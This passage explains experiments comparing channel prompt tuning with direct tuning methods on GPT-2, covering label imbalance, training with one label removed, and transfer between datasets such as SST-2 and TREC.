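To test the effect of label imbalance, they varied the share of negative reviews among the training examples from zero to one half on two film review datasets. The direct methods became less accurate as negative reviews became rarer, while the accuracy of channel prompt tuning hardly changed. When fewer than a quarter of the examples were negative, channel prompt tuning was more accurate than even fine-tuning all of GPT-2's weights. When the share was near one half, head tuning was as accurate as channel prompt tuning or more accurate.

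As with GenNLI, part of this probably comes from the prior, because the channel method treats all labels as equally common. Repeating the rare examples until both labels were equally common did help the direct methods.

In another test, they removed every training example of one label. On SST-2, that left only positive or only negative reviews. All the tuned direct methods scored 50.2 percent, because a model can fit such data by always giving the one remaining label. Channel prompt tuning scored 85.5 percent. The direct rule can handle a new label, since the corrected direct prompt scored 80.3 percent on SST-2 with no training at all, but tuning on a single label destroyed that ability. On TREC, which sorts questions by the type of answer they ask for, fine-tuning all the weights did much better than channel prompt tuning even with one label missing (50.8 against 34.3 percent).

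In their experiment closest to a change of source, Min and colleagues trained each method on one dataset and tested it on another. Channel prompt tuning did better than all the direct methods, including full fine-tuning, on every test dataset except TREC. When both datasets were about sentiment, its accuracy was close to that of a model trained on the target dataset. Scoring the text helped on unfamiliar sources in this experiment, which used only 16 training examples and a model from 2019. When Min and colleagues used the full training sets and tested on the same source, direct prompt tuning and head tuning both did better than the channel method.
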